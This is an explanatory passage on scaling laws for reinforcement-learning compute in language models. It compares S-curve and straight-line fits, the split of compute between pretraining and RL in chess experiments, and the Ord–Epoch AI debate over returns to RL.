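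Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, so part of the gain they found from asynchronous training comes from reducing the time GPUs sit idle rather than the number of operations.

### Two methods with different ceilings

Solving the formula for C gives the compute required to reach a pass rate R:

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

As R approaches A, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and C grows without limit. Above A there is no solution. Khatri and colleagues report these values for their recommended method with two batch sizes:

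| Batch size | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

Assuming that both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, the GPU-hours required are:

| Pass rate | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3,500 | 13,200 |
| 0.55 | 5,300 | 19,300 |
| 0.60 | 14,900 | 33,300 |
| 0.62 | Never reached | 48,900 |
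| 0.64 | Never reached | 131,000 |

The small batch looks much better at first, reaching a pass rate of 0.50 in about a quarter of the time. The curves cross after about 38,000 GPU-hours, at a pass rate of 0.608. A team that compared the two for 10,000 GPU-hours would pick the small batch, which would never reach 0.62 however long the team trained.

The prediction that the small batch will never reach 0.62 depends on its fitted ceiling, however. Khatri and colleagues used three repeated runs to estimate that the error margin on a ceiling is about 0.02. If the small batch's true ceiling were 0.63 and its other values stayed the same, it would reach 0.62 after about 15,000 hours, sooner than the large batch. The compute required to reach a level near the ceiling is therefore very uncertain even when the curve fits well. The compute required for lower levels is much less uncertain. For example,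 the same change in the ceiling lowers the requirement for 0.50 only from 3,500 hours to 3,200.

Each ceiling also applies to a particular method and model, not to the task in general. In one comparison, using 32-bit numbers for the calculations in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model, the mixture-of-experts Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71 and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. That figure excludes pretraining compute, which may have been far greater for the larger model.

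### Straight line or S-curve

Many runs end before the curve begins to flatten. Their results fit a straight line about as well:

R = R₀ + slope × log(C / C_ref)

C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. A straight line has no ceiling, so it can give a very different estimate from an S-curve of the compute needed for a high level of performance, even when both are based on the same data. For the batch size of 768, the S-curve rises at its midpoint by 0.34 for each tenfold increase in compute. A straight line with that slope reaches 0.55 after 4,800 GPU-hours, close to the S-curve's 5,300. But the line reaches 0.61 after 7,200 GPU-hours, while the S-curve always stays below that level.

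In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas on a 14-billion-parameter model. In one run, the model trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in another, on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the GPU-hours.

Within the fitted range, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond it, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run levelled off, and the S-curve better predicted its average score and several of its individual benchmarks. Neither curve was better for both runs, and a team could not have known from the first 200 steps which to trust. Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from a simplified model in which training shifts a language model's preferences among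 strategies it already has. Both formulas are approximations in that derivation and hold only over a limited range of compute, which is consistent with the observed results.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

All these language-model curves start from a pretrained model, and a better pretrained model could change the whole curve. Testing this on large models would be very expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games written as text, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and trained them by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and measured compute in FLOP.

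Most runs were too short to show a ceiling, so they fitted straight lines. For a model with N parameters and T pretraining tokens, the formula is:

pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a reference value of 10^20 FLOP. The function f sets the height of the line, and g sets its slope. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at C_ref. Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster. The formula predicted each run well when Shen and colleagues fitted it to the other runs.

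Pretraining thus helps twice, but its returns diminish. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues also used the fitted formula to search simulated budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, letting the model size vary. The best share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best.

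These percentages probably don't carry over to commercial models, whose budgets are many thousands of times larger and whose tasks are far more varied. A second experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems, found the same pattern in height and slope but didn't establish the best split. The split still matters for any estimate of total compute, because a developer who puts too much into either stage will use more compute than necessary.

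The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on how success is measured. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt. For the larger models, it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise that share.

### Ord and Epoch AI on the returns to reinforcement learning

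Ord's companion paper on how reinforcement learning scales led to a dispute over how much compute further progress will require. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his estimate and replies to it. Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Each shows scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, over roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. The score rose from about 20% to 80% as compute for answering increased, and from about 33% to 66% as compute for reinforcement learning increased.

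The second slope is roughly half the first. To match the gain from 100 times more answering compute, Ord concluded, a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The calculation is:

factor = 10^(points to gain / points gained per tenfold increase)

If the slope is exactly half, or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes 10^4 times as much compute. With the percentages as quoted, the slope is 16.5 points and the factor is about 4,300, so a small difference in reading the chart reduces the estimate by more than half.

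Epoch AI objects that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. It adds that better methods have probably steepened the curve since o1. As evidence, it cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, at a much smaller scale, in which their method's slope was more than twice that of an older one. Doubling the slope would reduce the compute factor to its square root, from 4,300 to about 66. Ord checked his reading against OpenAI's chart for the later model o3 and against the differences between successive models, and found them broadly consistent. But successive models also differ in other ways, so comparing them supports his reading less than it seems to.

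Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking, using extra compute to answer often seems the more efficient choice. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, which makes every use more expensive. But it replies that this expense falls quickly, very roughly five- to tenfold a year for a fixed level of capability. For example, scoring 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems cost about a third as much in December 2025 as it had eight months earlier. The size of Ord's factor is therefore doubtful, though there is better support for its direction.

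The Hex results seem to point in the opposite direction, since ten times as much training replaced fifteen times as much search. But Jones varied all of an agent's training, starting from random weights, while OpenAI's chart shows the effect of varying only reinforcement learning, the last stage of an existing model's training. According to Epoch AI, that stage then used a small fraction of the total training compute. If it was 1%, using 100 times as much would only have roughly doubled the total. The returns to reinforcement learning therefore look poor per tenfold increase but much better per additional FLOP of training.

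### Predictions far from the data

Most successful predictions for language models are for problems like those used in training. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems held back from the training collection. Scores on an outside contest also rose, but this doesn't establish how well a model's gains carry over to other tests. Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to outside benchmarks and found that predictions for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. A company that wants an agent to do office work would have to use the less reliable kind of prediction.

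A prediction from a curve also depends on the method staying the same. The fit may accurately predict the effect of the next doubling of compute, but even a different number format can change the ceiling. Developers will probably make many such changes over the months of a large project, and they may need much less compute than predicted. The prediction can also be too low, since some methods became unstable in longer runs. The version of DeepSeek's method that Khatri and colleagues tested broke down after 6,000 GPU-hours.

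Public data also stop far below the scale of the largest runs. The largest run behind these curves took 100,000 GPU-hours on GB200s. If half of the estimated 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 went to reinforcement learning, that stage used about 1,200 times as many GPU-hours. A prediction from the public curve would therefore have to hold over about ten doublings of compute, or somewhat fewer because a GB200 is faster than an H100, while the published tests cover one or two doublings.
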